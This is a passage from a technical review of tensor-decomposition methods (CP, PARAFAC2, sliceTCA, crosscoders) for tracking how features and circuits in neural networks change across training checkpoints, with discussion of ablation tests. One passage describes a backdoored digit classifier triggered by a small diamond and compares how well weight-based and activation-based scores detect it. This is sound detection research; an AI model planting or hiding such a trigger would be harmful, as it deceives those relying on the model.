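The standard algorithm uses the factorization $W_t=P_t\Delta$, where $P_t$ has orthonormal columns and $\Delta$ is a small matrix shared by all checkpoints. It finds the best $P_t$ for each checkpoint, uses it to bring the slice into a common frame, fits an ordinary CP model to the aligned slices, and repeats these steps. This approach makes it hard to impose other constraints on $W_t$, such as non-negativity. Roald and colleagues' newer algorithm allows such constraints.

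PARAFAC2 does not use the fact that neuron 207 at one checkpoint is the same neuron at the next. This is useful for comparing training runs, since the slices may come from networks whose neurons do not match, or even from networks of different widths. Within one run, however, it discards real information. In the toy tensor from the start, nothing turns, and CP recovered the two components uniquely because the false pair with neuron vectors $(1,0,-1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ could not reproduce checkpoint 2. PARAFAC2 can fit the tensor with that false pair by letting the first neuron vector be $(1,1,0)$ at checkpoint 2 and $(1,0,-1)$ at checkpoint 3, which have the same length. An analyst would then report a turn of 60 degrees. More checkpoints would remove this particular ambiguity if the strengths varied enough.

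As in CP, two features that emerge together and keep a constant ratio can't be separated, however many checkpoints there are. The similarity tables are then all multiples of one another, so together they hold no more information than a single table. Recording several token positions can help by adding a fourth mode. Roald and colleagues note that with a fourth mode, the model no longer needs its constraint for uniqueness.

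Noise is a particular problem when a feature is emerging. Roald and colleagues show that the error in a component's pattern at slice $t$ is proportional to $1/a_{tr}$. At 5% of its final strength, a feature's direction therefore has 20 times the error it has at full strength, and an apparent turn may be mostly noise. The sign can also be arbitrary at each checkpoint, because reversing both $a_{tr}$ and the neuron vector changes nothing if we also reverse both for every component whose neuron vector is not orthogonal to it. Requiring the strengths to be non-negative prevents the false 180-degree turns that these reversals can cause.

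PARAFAC2's assumption of constant angles is harder to justify for a network than for some other data. Roald and colleagues list successful uses in brain imaging and in chromatography, where the same chemical may pass through the column slightly earlier or later in each run. They add that the model can find meaningful patterns even when data violate the constraint somewhat. In a network with hundreds of neurons, unrelated features have directions almost at right angles, so two of them could turn independently without changing the angle between them much. But if training splits a general feature for nouns into separate features for people and places, their directions start out almost the same and then move apart, and PARAFAC2 cannot represent this change.

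### SliceTCA

Pellegrino and colleagues developed slice tensor component analysis (sliceTCA) for brain activity in which the pattern over neurons may itself change. The formula appears in Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic, in *Disentangling Mixed Classes of Covariability in Large-Scale Neural Data*, an earlier version of the same study. Each component is a vector along one mode times a free matrix over the other two. For activations recorded during training,

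$$x_{ntc}\approx\sum_{r} w_{nr}\,U^{(r)}_{tc}+\sum_{r} a_{tr}\,Q^{(r)}_{nc}+\sum_{r} b_{cr}\,M^{(r)}_{nt},$$

where each sum may have a different number of components. A neuron-type component, in the first sum, keeps one neuron pattern but can respond to different conditions at every checkpoint. A checkpoint-type component has a fixed table of responses that only grows or shrinks. A condition-type component always responds to the same conditions, but its neuron pattern is free to change, so a single one describes the moving feature. CP is the special case in which every matrix has rank one.

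This flexibility requires many more numbers. In the 512 × 20 × 64 tensor, one condition-type component has $64+512\times20=10{,}304$ of them, compared with 596 for a CP component. It also brings back the rotation problem. Pellegrino and colleagues show that fitting only one type is the same as factorising an unfolding, so any invertible mixture of the components fits equally well. With more than one type, there is a further ambiguity. For any vector $z$ over checkpoints,

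$$w_nU_{tc}+b_cM_{nt}=w_n\,(U_{tc}-z_tb_c)+b_c\,(M_{nt}+w_nz_t).$$

The term $w_nz_tb_c$, itself a CP component, can move from one type to the other without changing the fit, so the data do not fully determine how much activity belongs to fixed neuron patterns and how much to changing ones. Pellegrino and colleagues propose a way to choose one solution, using the fact that mixing components within a type leaves that type's total contribution unchanged. Like PCA's ranking by variance, this is a convention for choosing between equally good fits.

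SliceTCA can still describe the data much better than CP. Pellegrino and colleagues simulated neurons that received two inputs. One was a sensory signal whose weights changed during learning, at a different rate for each neuron. The other was a general signal with fixed weights and a time course that varied from trial to trial. SliceTCA recovered each input with one component, while CP and PCA needed many more components.

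They also used sliceTCA on recordings from a monkey's motor and premotor cortex during reaching. One component had a fixed time course within each trial but neuron weights that could change between trials, so it corresponds to a condition-type component here. It peaked about 100 milliseconds before the movement began. Its weights in premotor cortex reflected the direction and curvature of the coming reach, although neither was an input to the method. Nothing comparable exists yet for networks in training, but a closely related model has been popular in that field under another name.

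### Crosscoders as tensor decompositions

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and its feature activation is how strongly a given input uses it. A crosscoder fits one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, both used crosscoders to study language models during pretraining. In the notation used here, the basic model for an input $c$, usually one token in its context, is

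$$f(c)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_tE_t\,x_t(c)+e\Big),\qquad \hat x_t(c)=V_t f(c)+m_t .$$

The encoder matrices $E_t$ combine the activations from all checkpoints into one list of feature activations $f(c)$. The decoder matrix $V_t$ holds one direction $v_{tr}$ for each feature $r$ at checkpoint $t$, and $m_t$ is an offset that works much like centring over conditions. Training minimises

$$\sum_t\lVert x_t(c)-\hat x_t(c)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_r f_r(c)\,\lVert v_{tr}\rVert ,$$

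averaged over inputs. The second term keeps the number of active features small. Including the length of $v_{tr}$, called the decoder norm, stops the model from avoiding the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and enlarging the directions.

If one ignores how the encoder computes the feature activations and writes $b_{cr}$ for $f_r(c)$, the crosscoder becomes

$$x_{ntc}\approx\sum_r b_{cr}\,M^{(r)}_{nt},\qquad M^{(r)}=\big[v_{1r},\dots,v_{Tr}\big],$$

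plus the offset. A crosscoder feature is thus a condition vector times a neuron-by-checkpoint matrix, exactly like a condition-type component of sliceTCA. If $M^{(r)}$ has rank one, all of the feature's directions are multiples of a single vector, and the feature is a CP component. The singular values of the stacked directions therefore test CP's assumption one feature at a time. This link is an inference from the algebra, and neither study reports such a test. For the moving feature at the start, the squared singular values are 3 and 1, so one fixed direction accounts for 75% of $M$. A feature that only grows would score 100%.

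Without sparsity or non-negativity, the crosscoder form is just a factorisation of the condition unfolding, so the rotation problem returns. More checkpoints don't help, because the directions can differ at each one.

Non-negativity and sparsity can identify the components when the checkpoints no longer do. In the toy tensor, the true condition vectors are $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,1,0)$. Non-negativity rules out alternatives such as $(0,-1,1,0)$. Among the remaining two-feature solutions, any mixture of the true vectors, such as $(2,1,1,0)$, responds to more conditions than either vector alone, so sparsity favours the true pair. This would work even if both components had emerged at the same checkpoint, a case CP cannot handle.

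However, sparsity is a modern form of the "simple structure" that Harshman objected to, and it can distort which features are found. If the dictionary has room for a third feature, the crosscoder loss on the toy tensor is lower for a false solution that has a separate feature for each of the three active conditions. Only one feature is then active when $s$ and $u$ are both present, and the total penalty falls from 8.49 to 8.11 (before multiplying by $\lambda$) with no loss of accuracy. The feature for "$s$ and $u$ together" points along $(1,1,0)$ at checkpoint 2 and $(1,2,1)$ at checkpoint 3. It appears to turn by 30 degrees because another component, with a fixed direction, has arrived. A matrix $M^{(r)}$ with rank above one can therefore mean either that a feature turned or that the dictionary merged features that emerged at different times.

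| Model | Slice at checkpoint $t$ | What stays fixed | What can make it identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP | $W\,\mathrm{diag}(a_t)\,B^T$ | Neuron and condition patterns | Learning curves that differ |
| PARAFAC2 | $W_t\,\mathrm{diag}(a_t)\,B^T$ | Condition patterns, and inner products between neuron patterns | The fixed inner products, with enough checkpoints |
| SliceTCA, condition type only | $V_tB^T$ | Condition patterns | A convention for choosing one solution |
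| Crosscoder | $V_tB^T$ | Condition patterns (the feature activations) | Sparse, non-negative feature activations |

### Crosscoders on a few checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues studied three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. For each model, they picked four checkpoints where accuracy on subject–verb agreement or the similarity of activations changed. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between the first and third. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, using the middle layer's output on 400 million tokens.

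To find out which features mattered for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set the feature to zero. Their relative indirect effect is the feature's share at each checkpoint,

$$\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{tr}|}{\sum_{s}|\mathrm{IE}_{sr}|}.$$

In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns for people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Features that mattered early often detected particular word pieces, such as "-ans", while later ones detected grammatical classes such as prepositions. The last two checkpoints mostly shared their most important features, but many features mattered at only one of the two, even though accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, features shared between languages, especially those written in Latin script, replaced some single-language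 features.

This is useful evidence that a model can keep changing internally after its accuracy stops improving. It is weaker evidence about direction, because the analysis compares how much each feature matters rather than where it points. The shares also use absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another appears to have a steady role. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients and say that such estimates do not guarantee a causal relationship. Describing features also involved some subjective judgement, and features from early checkpoints were harder to interpret.

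### Crosscoders across 32 checkpoints

Ge and colleagues tracked features at much shorter intervals. They used 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. They fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter models on 800 million tokens. The largest dictionary for the small model had 98,304 features, each with separate encoder and decoder directions for every checkpoint. This dictionary has about 4.8 billion parameters, 30 times as many as the model itself.

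They measured a feature's strength at each checkpoint by its decoder norm. To check this measure, they trained linear probes at every checkpoint to predict when each feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the norms, so a feature was generally easier to read from the activations when its norm was larger.

Most features developed in one of two ways. Some were present at random initialisation, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form at about step 1,000, and most of these stayed above a threshold strength for more than 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity.

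In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That is surprisingly late, since *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* found that Pythia models could already do induction well at step 1,000. The later features may refine an ability the model already had, so their timing does not show when the ability emerged.

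To test causation, Ge and colleagues ranked features by their estimated contribution to three tasks: subject–verb agreement, induction, and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Removing a few tens of top-ranked features disrupted performance on each task across the checkpoints, and in an agreement task it did far more damage than removing the same number of random features. Keeping only the top features usually restored performance, but not for indirect objects. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns emerged before features that mark the end of the phrase between noun and verb. The features that contributed most also changed over training.

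The results on direction are the most relevant to CP, which assumes that each feature's direction stays fixed. Features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions afterward. They then turned slowly, and the final directions were still clearly similar to those just after step 1,000. This suggests that CP's assumption is a reasonable approximation for much of training, but not for a tensor that includes the earliest checkpoints.

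The abrupt turn is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measurement covers features that emerge during training, and most of them barely exist before step 1,000. A weak feature's direction is hard to estimate, as in PARAFAC2, and two unrelated directions in this model's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. An absent feature would therefore seem to turn by about 90 degrees when it appeared. Ge and colleagues also started each feature from the same direction at every checkpoint, so the early directions could agree with one another because fitting the data had hardly changed them.

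One way to separate noise from a real turn is to estimate each direction twice, from two separate halves of the text. Let $\rho_t$ be the cosine between the two estimates at checkpoint $t$. If the errors are independent, the cosine between estimates from different checkpoints is approximately

$$\cos(\hat v_s,\hat v_t)\approx\sqrt{\rho_s\rho_t}\,\cos(v_s,v_t).$$

If $\rho=0.1$ at step 512 and $\rho=0.9$ at step 1,000, a direction that never moved would give a cosine of 0.3, as if it had turned 73 degrees.

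### A crosscoder on output weights

He et al. fitted crosscoders to the output weights that turn a model's final hidden state into scores for each token. These weights form a tensor indexed by hidden dimension, checkpoint and vocabulary token, so tokens replace input conditions. The fitting requires no text or activations. They used 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B, and the dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance.

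He and colleagues located the early reorganisation of the output weights with a score built from six measures, two of which concerned changes in direction. For Pythia, 20 of 21 dictionaries gave the same window, and the peak stood out from a null model that shifted the six measures in time independently. For OLMo 2, the peak did not stand out from the null model. Because the score combines all six measures, it doesn't show how far a typical feature turned. In a separate check without any dictionary, the leading directions of Pythia's output weights moved most between steps 128 and 512. This is good evidence of real early rotation, though in the weights rather than the activations.

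In their causal test, He and colleagues read hidden states from step 1,000 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the final output weights. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement was 90%. It fell to 49% when they removed eight selected features, but was 93% when they removed matched random features instead, and 94% when they kept only the eight. These eight features clearly carry the agreement distinction in the reconstructed weights. But the running model never combines early states with final weights, so the test does not show how the model chose verbs at step 1,000.

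### Features that seem to come and go

The sparsity penalty can make a feature look absent when it is only weak. Suppose that a feature's activation is always 0 or 1 and its true strength at checkpoint $t$ is $a_t$. With the penalty $\lambda\lVert v_{tr}\rVert$, the best decoder norm is

$$\max\!\left(0,\;a_t-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

For $\lambda=0.4$, true strengths of 0.15, 0.5 and 1 become 0, 0.3 and 0.8. The feature seems specific to the later checkpoints, and its growth looks steeper than it was. Both Ge et al. and He et al. used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, so it shrinks strong features less but still shrinks weak ones.

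A dictionary can also split one feature across periods of training. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text, each appearing and vanishing abruptly in a different stretch of training. When they varied the dictionary size from 6,144 to 98,304 features, larger dictionaries split the concept among more features, but almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. They describe such cases as rare and suggest that the inputs activating the feature change slightly during training. An analyst who saw only the largest dictionary might report that circuits repeatedly replaced one another. Each fragment could also pass the singular-value test, because its direction may hardly change within a short period.

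He and colleagues measured how much such life histories depend on the settings. They called a feature early-decaying, persistent or late-emerging according to its decoder norm over training, and compared dictionaries fitted to the same weights:

| Model | Features in dictionary | Sparsity weight | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
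| Pythia-1B | 16,384 | 0.3 | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24% | 64% | 11% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 0.4 | 43% | 1% | 55% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The choice of checkpoints also affected the results. When He and colleagues fitted the largest Pythia-1B dictionary only on checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share of early-decaying features fell from 24% to 0.02%. The drop came from refitting the dictionary, because the share was still 25% when they kept the original features and only excluded the checkpoints before step 256.

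Random seeds had much less effect on these summaries, which agreed within about one percentage point. The individual features may still differ between seeds. He and colleagues cite earlier work showing that sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features, and they state that the crosscoder's invariance to rescaling does not make its factorisation unique. Ge and colleagues found the same two broad courses in two more Pythia runs and in a GPT-2 model, but this too is evidence about the overall pattern rather than individual features.

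### Measuring a turn

An analyst who wants to know whether CP suits a particular feature can reduce most of these problems in four steps:

1. Refit the crosscoder with a different seed and a smaller dictionary, and keep features that respond to the same inputs each time. If several features respond to nearly the same inputs at different periods, treat them as one.
2. Hold the feature activations fixed and re-estimate the directions at each checkpoint by ordinary least squares, without the sparsity penalty.
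3. Do this on two halves of the text, and leave out checkpoints where the halves disagree.
4. Stack the remaining directions and compute the singular values. Compare the share outside the first one with the share that noise alone would produce, judging from the difference between the halves.

For a labelled variable with two values, such as a singular or plural subject, the difference between the two average activations gives one direction per checkpoint, so no crosscoder is needed. These directions can be stacked into a matrix. If one singular value accounts for nearly all of the matrix from step 1,000 onwards but not over the whole run, the analyst can fit CP to the later checkpoints and describe the earlier ones separately.

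## Testing whether a component reflects a circuit

A component describes neurons whose activity changes together. Calling it a circuit implies that the network's behaviour depends on those neurons, which a good fit cannot establish. For example, one group of neurons may respond to every plural subject while other neurons determine whether the next word is "is" or "are". It makes sense to run the least demanding tests first. Controls need only more data and more fits, a comparison with the weights needs no further runs, and interventions require running an altered copy of every checkpoint.

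### Controls

One control is to retrain the network from other random seeds and look for the same kind of component, though what counts as the same depends on the task. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned to add modulo 31, and the output scores of networks that differed only in their initial weights had a correlation of 0.446. Networks solve this task by combining waves of a few frequencies, and the frequencies differ between runs. A component that follows one frequency may therefore have no exact counterpart in the next run, even if both networks add in the same way.

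Another control is to test the component on new prompts. The analyst holds the fitted neuron and checkpoint factors fixed and estimates each new prompt's condition weight by regression. If the component represents the subject's number, prompts with singular and plural subjects should still get clearly different weights when the nouns and sentence structures are new. If they don't, the component probably reflects the wording of the original prompts.

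Shuffling the condition labels can test the analyst's interpretation of a component. With 16 noun pairs, for example, one can swap the labels "singular" and "plural" for a random selection of pairs and recompute the correlation between labels and condition factors. Shuffling the prompts themselves in the same way at every checkpoint would not change the fit, because CP ignores the order of the conditions. An analyst who picked the best match among ten components should also take the best of ten after each shuffle, because the highest of ten correlations tends to be larger by chance than a single one.

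Another shuffle reorders the prompts separately at each checkpoint before refitting the decomposition, which destroys every response that persists from one checkpoint to the next. This control is easy to beat because even a network that learned nothing would respond to the same words in the same way at every checkpoint. A stricter control trains a second network on the same inputs with randomly reassigned answers. Components that also appear in that network reflect the inputs or general growth rather than the task.

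The next test is timing, because a component that appears after a behaviour cannot explain why the behaviour emerged. A component that appears earlier is a candidate, but it may precede the behaviour by many checkpoints. Suppose that a circuit's contribution to the score of the correct verb grows by 0.2 at each checkpoint, while the rest of the network favours the wrong verb by 2. Accuracy then changes only after checkpoint 10. A graded measure, such as the difference between the two verbs' scores, would show the circuit's growth much sooner.

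In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer that learned to add modulo 113. Its circuit for addition formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen examples stayed flat. That loss fell only over the next 4,600 epochs, as weight decay removed the memorised solution.

The parts of one circuit can also form at different times. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) screened checkpoints of the language model OLMo 1B for heads that perform induction. Two of the three heads in the final circuit passed the screening threshold after 10 billion tokens, or 0.3% of training. In the models studied, the remaining heads passed it more slowly, often because their scores stayed close to the threshold. Comparing whole learning curves is therefore better than comparing single onset dates, and refitting the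 decomposition on resampled prompts shows how much the curve varies.

### Comparing a component with the weights

The simplest check on a component recorded in a hidden layer is to multiply its neuron factor by the layer's outgoing weights. This gives the direction that the component writes to the residual stream, and the model's output weights convert that direction into a change in each token's score. A component for plural subjects should raise the score of "are" relative to "is", and by more than a random shuffle of the same neuron factor would. The calculation leaves out the effect of later layers, so it works best near the end of the network. Repeating it at every checkpoint shows when the connection formed. In the recurrent network of Williams and colleagues, the corresponding evidence was the match between the neuron factor and the leading eigenvector of the weights.

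A more ambitious approach is to decompose the weights themselves. In *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick stacked a recurrent network's weight matrices over the course of learning and required the stack to have a CP form. On trial $k$, the weights and the units' states follow

$$J_k=\sum_{r=1}^{R}s_{kr}\,p_rq_r^T,\qquad \dot z=-z+J_k\,\phi(z)+B\,i .$$

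Here $z$ holds the states, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and $B\,i$ is the external input. The vectors $p_r$ and $q_r$ are the same on every trial, and only the strengths $s_{kr}$ change. For 100 units and 250 trials, five components require 2,250 numbers, compared with 2.5 million for a separate weight matrix on each trial.

If a component's strength $s$ changes gradually in the weights, the activations can still change abruptly. For example, if the network has a single component with $p=q$, both of length 1, and $\phi$ is tanh, then near zero the position $y$ along $p$ follows $\dot y\approx(s-1)\,y$. While $s$ is below 1, $y$ returns to zero. Once $s$ passes 1, $y$ moves away from zero and settles at one of two opposite values, so the network can store a yes-or-no choice.

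They fitted this model to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of a macaque that was learning to reach for targets while a force pushed its hand off course. The inputs could differ only between conditions, so any change over trials of the same condition had to come from the weights. The fit favoured smooth changes in the weights. To test the model, they held out blocks of 100 milliseconds by 50 trials and scored only the interior of each block. Activations recorded at neighbouring checkpoints need the same precaution.

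A network with fixed weights explained only about 5% less of the variance than one whose weights could change freely on every trial, so most of the variance had little to do with learning. Five components were enough to perform about as well as the fully flexible network. When the force stopped, the strengths related to the target returned to their earlier values, while those related to timing within the movement stayed changed.

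At low ranks, the recurrent model also predicted held-out activity better than CP or a truncated SVD fitted directly to the activity. The comparison matched ranks rather than parameter counts, and the recurrent model also learns its inputs and a readout. Still, the result fits Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick's explanation that the nonlinear function spreads simple dynamics over many dimensions of activity. If so, it may take several CP components to describe how one change in the weights affects the activations, so the number of components is a poor estimate of the number of circuits.

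Nobody could check the inferred weights against the monkey's synapses, so the study repeated the analysis on a recurrent network trained on the task. The network's initial training changed its weights by a matrix of rank 3. Adapting to the force then added changes of tensor rank 2. These changes were so small that CP on the raw weights would have shown only the first three components, but they became visible after subtracting the pre-adaptation weights. A low-rank model fitted only to the network's activity stopped improving at rank 5, as expected from 3 + 2. It also recovered the new complex eigenvalues that let the activity rotate to counter the force.

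Two theorems help to explain the low ranks. The gradient of the loss with respect to the recurrent weights is

$$G=\int e(t)\,\phi(z(t))^T\,dt ,$$

where $e(t)$ is the sensitivity of the loss to the state at time $t$. If either the activity or the sensitivity stays in a few dimensions, $G$ has low rank. The first theorem puts this in terms of singular values:

$$\sigma_r(G)\le\min\{\sigma_1(\phi)\,\sigma_r(e),\;\sigma_1(e)\,\sigma_r(\phi)\}.$$

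The first theorem holds for nonlinear networks but covers only one gradient at a time. The second covers the whole stack of weights, but only for linear networks with restricted starting states. If the initial weights have rank $R_0$ and the network has $m$ inputs and $d$ outputs, every later weight matrix has rank at most $2R_0+m+d$, and the weight tensor has rank at most $(2R_0+m+d)^2$. With zero initial weights, one input and one output, the tensor's rank is at most 4.

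The second bound is of little use for ordinary random initial weights, which have full rank. For 50 units, one input and one output, the bound is 10,404, but no 50 × 50 × $K$ tensor can have a rank above 2,500. Neither theorem limits the CP rank of a transformer's activations. At most, they make it plausible that training on a simple task changes the weights in a few directions, which is a reason to look for the same directions in the activations.

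### Two learning phases in a decision task

In a master's project at Edinburgh, *Using Tensor Decomposition to Understand the Emergence of Recurrent Neural Networks’ Dynamics*, Müller (2024) applied CP to the recurrent weights of ten networks during training. The networks received pulses that varied in location (left or right) and frequency (low or high), and a context cue determined whether they should judge location or frequency. Five networks had 20 units and five had 100. Müller sampled the weights every 1,000 steps, which gave 20 × 20 × 120 tensors for the smaller networks.

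For one 20-unit network, Müller decomposed the change in weights between neighbouring samples into three components. Their strengths peaked at steps 21,000 and 27,000. At the first peak, the loss began to fall and the network used both kinds of evidence equally, whatever the context. By the second peak, it used only the relevant kind. The loss curve did not change markedly at the second peak, so the loss alone would probably not have revealed this change in behaviour.

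This is direct but weak evidence that CP can pick out learning phases in an artificial network. Most of the ten networks had only one main peak, which Müller attributes to the two phases overlapping. Six ways of choosing the rank gave ranks from 1 to 97, and Müller picked three components mainly because they were easy to interpret. Müller linked peaks to phases by comparing the peaks' timing with the networks' choices, and did not remove a component to see whether the matching ability disappeared. The project decomposed weights, so it also doesn't show that CP on activations would have found the same phases.

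### Changes that the activations miss

An activation tensor contains only responses to the chosen conditions. A circuit that none of the prompts activates is missing from it, however many checkpoints the researcher saves. The weight-based similarity score of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoids this problem for networks built from multiplication. The simplest such layer computes each output $y_i$ from the inputs $x_j$ as

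$$y_i=\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}\,x_jx_k,\qquad T=\sum_h d_h\otimes l_h\otimes r_h .$$

The weight tensor $T$ is therefore already in CP form, with one component per hidden unit. The score is the cosine between two networks' weight tensors. It is computed to equal the similarity of their outputs averaged over normally distributed random inputs, so it does not depend on a sample of real data.

One test used an image classifier trained to read digits and then taught to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the picture. This backdoor worked on 96% of attempts, while accuracy on ordinary validation images was still 81%. The test measured how sharply each score separated checkpoints before the backdoor training from those after it.

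| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Weight tensors | 0.24 |
| Weight tensors, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Ordinary images hardly revealed the backdoor. Images with the diamond revealed it better than the weights did, but using them requires knowing about the diamond in advance. CP on activations has the same weakness as any method that relies on ordinary images, because it can miss behavior that appears only under conditions not included in the analysis.

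Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also trained a one-layer network of this type on addition modulo 113. They compared every pair of checkpoints and found three blocks, corresponding to initialisation, memorisation and the final solution. The weights kept reorganising after validation accuracy became perfect, and the network's frequencies settled only near the end of training. An ICLR blog post reported three similar phases in an ordinary transformer, using a cruder method that fitted a hidden Markov model to summary statistics of the weights, such as their norms.

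Their two-layer language model is a harder case. Only the weight-based score revealed distinct stages, and the measures that missed the later ones included a comparison of final-layer activations on ordinary text. The later stages are probably real, because a separate measure of how well the model had learned common word sequences also kept changing for most of training. But there was no known circuit to compare them with. Normally distributed inputs are also very different from text, so some of the changes may only affect how the model handles inputs it would never receive.

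### Removing and restoring a component

The most direct test is to change a component and measure the behaviour. Let $h$ be the activation vector for one prompt at checkpoint $t$, $\bar h_t$ the mean over prompts, and $w_r$ the component's neuron factor. The corresponding row $d_r$ of the pseudoinverse of $W$ estimates the component's strength from the activations. Two altered versions of $h$ are then useful:

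$$h_{\text{removed}}=h-w_r\,d_r^T(h-\bar h_t),\qquad h_{\text{restored}}=\bar h_t+w_r\,d_r^T(h-\bar h_t).$$

Two interventions test whether a component reflects a circuit. The first sets the component to its average and leaves everything else unchanged. If this destroys the behaviour, the network needs the component at that checkpoint. The second sets everything to its average and then restores only the component. If this brings the behaviour back, the component carries enough information in that layer to produce it. Earlier tests of crosscoder features used the same logic.

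The row $d_r$ matters because components can share neurons. In the toy tensor, component 1 has neuron weights $(1,1,0)$ and the response to $u$ is $(0,1,1)$. Projecting out the direction $(1,1,0)$ would change that response to $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$ and damage component 2. With $d_1=\tfrac13(2,1,-1)$, the estimated strength of component 1 in the response to $u$ is zero, so removing component 1 leaves that response unchanged.

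The value used to replace a component's activation also affects the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that simple ablations can push activations into states that never occur naturally, and that different replacements can yield different circuits for the same task. Using the component's activation from another real prompt is often safer than setting it to zero. If the methods disagree, the component's role is still uncertain.

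Any ablation does some damage, so the damage from ablating a component should be compared with that from ablating other directions that carry as much variance. A random direction among 512 neurons is too weak a control, because it contains on average only 1/512 of the variance. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) similarly treats each group of heads that are active together as a hypothesis, removes the group, and compares the damage with that from removing five matched random groups. CP components should also be treated as hypotheses to test. Five controls are too few for a firm conclusion, because a group with no special role would do the most damage of the six in about one test out of six.

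The result of an ablation also depends on when in training it is done. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that removing single heads shortly after an ability appeared recovered the known circuit in 10 of 11 combinations of ability and model size. At late checkpoints the same test no longer detected the circuits, because they had spread into redundant copies. A component that is unnecessary at the end of training may have been essential when the behaviour emerged, so it is worth repeating the intervention at every checkpoint.

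None of these interventions changes what the network learns, so testing whether one component helps another to form requires intervening during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) clamped parts of the induction circuit during training, for example by forcing a first-layer head always to attend to the previous token. Most versions of this clamp moved the abrupt improvement only slightly earlier or later. The exception was clamping every first-layer head. An analyst could also hold a CP component at zero while training continues. If the behaviour emerged anyway, the network would have another way to learn it.

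### Which components are sufficient?

The broadest study of interventions across checkpoints so far is *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* by Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, from August 2026. It covers seven language models, including three Pythia models and OLMo 1B, with eight checkpoints and six feed-forward layers from each. At every layer and checkpoint, the researchers fitted four two-way decompositions: SVD, independent component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), and a version of NMF that requires only the components' strengths to be non-negative.

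They gave each component a gate between 0 and 1 and penalised open gates. They then rebuilt the layer's output from the gated components and put it back into the model. They chose the gates to match one of four targets: the layer's activations, the predictions of a trained readout, the model's own predictions, or the activations of the final checkpoint. They fitted the decompositions on up to 8,000 text sequences, chose the gates on another 4,000 and measured the effects on 3,000 more. The table gives medians over the models.

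| Target | Components kept | Relative change in predictions | Accuracy lost | Activation variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 points | 21.5% |
| A trained readout | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 points | 27.0% |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 points | 95.9% |
| The final checkpoint's activations | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 points | 100.6% |

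Fewer than a tenth of the components were enough to preserve the model's predictions, even though they left nearly all the variance unexplained. For a small error $\Delta$ in the activations, the change in predictions is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\!\left[\Delta^T S_t\,\Delta\right],$$

where $S_t$ measures how sensitive the rest of the network is in each direction. CP minimises $\mathbb E\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which treats all directions alike. The share of variance that a component explains is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

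But the 6.6% may not be a circuit either. In up to 31% of the cases for a given model, no gate was above one half. Replacing most of one layer's output apparently did little harm in those cases, perhaps because the residual stream carried the necessary information past that layer. A result like this shows that the layer was not needed for the prediction. To show that the remaining components matter, one would also have to remove them and find that performance falls.

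The study is also less informative about timing than its design suggests. In the Pythia models, the gated reconstructions changed the predictions more at later checkpoints, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 for the first three targets. In one EuroBERT model, the correlations were −0.79 to −0.62. Bernas and colleagues say that they do not estimate when a component becomes sufficient. They had one training run per model and fitted every checkpoint separately, so no component carries over from one checkpoint to the next. Their first Pythia checkpoint was at step 1,000 or later, after induction had formed. CP would supply components that last across checkpoints, and the same interventions could then be used to test when each becomes necessary or sufficient.

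### A proposed test on modular addition

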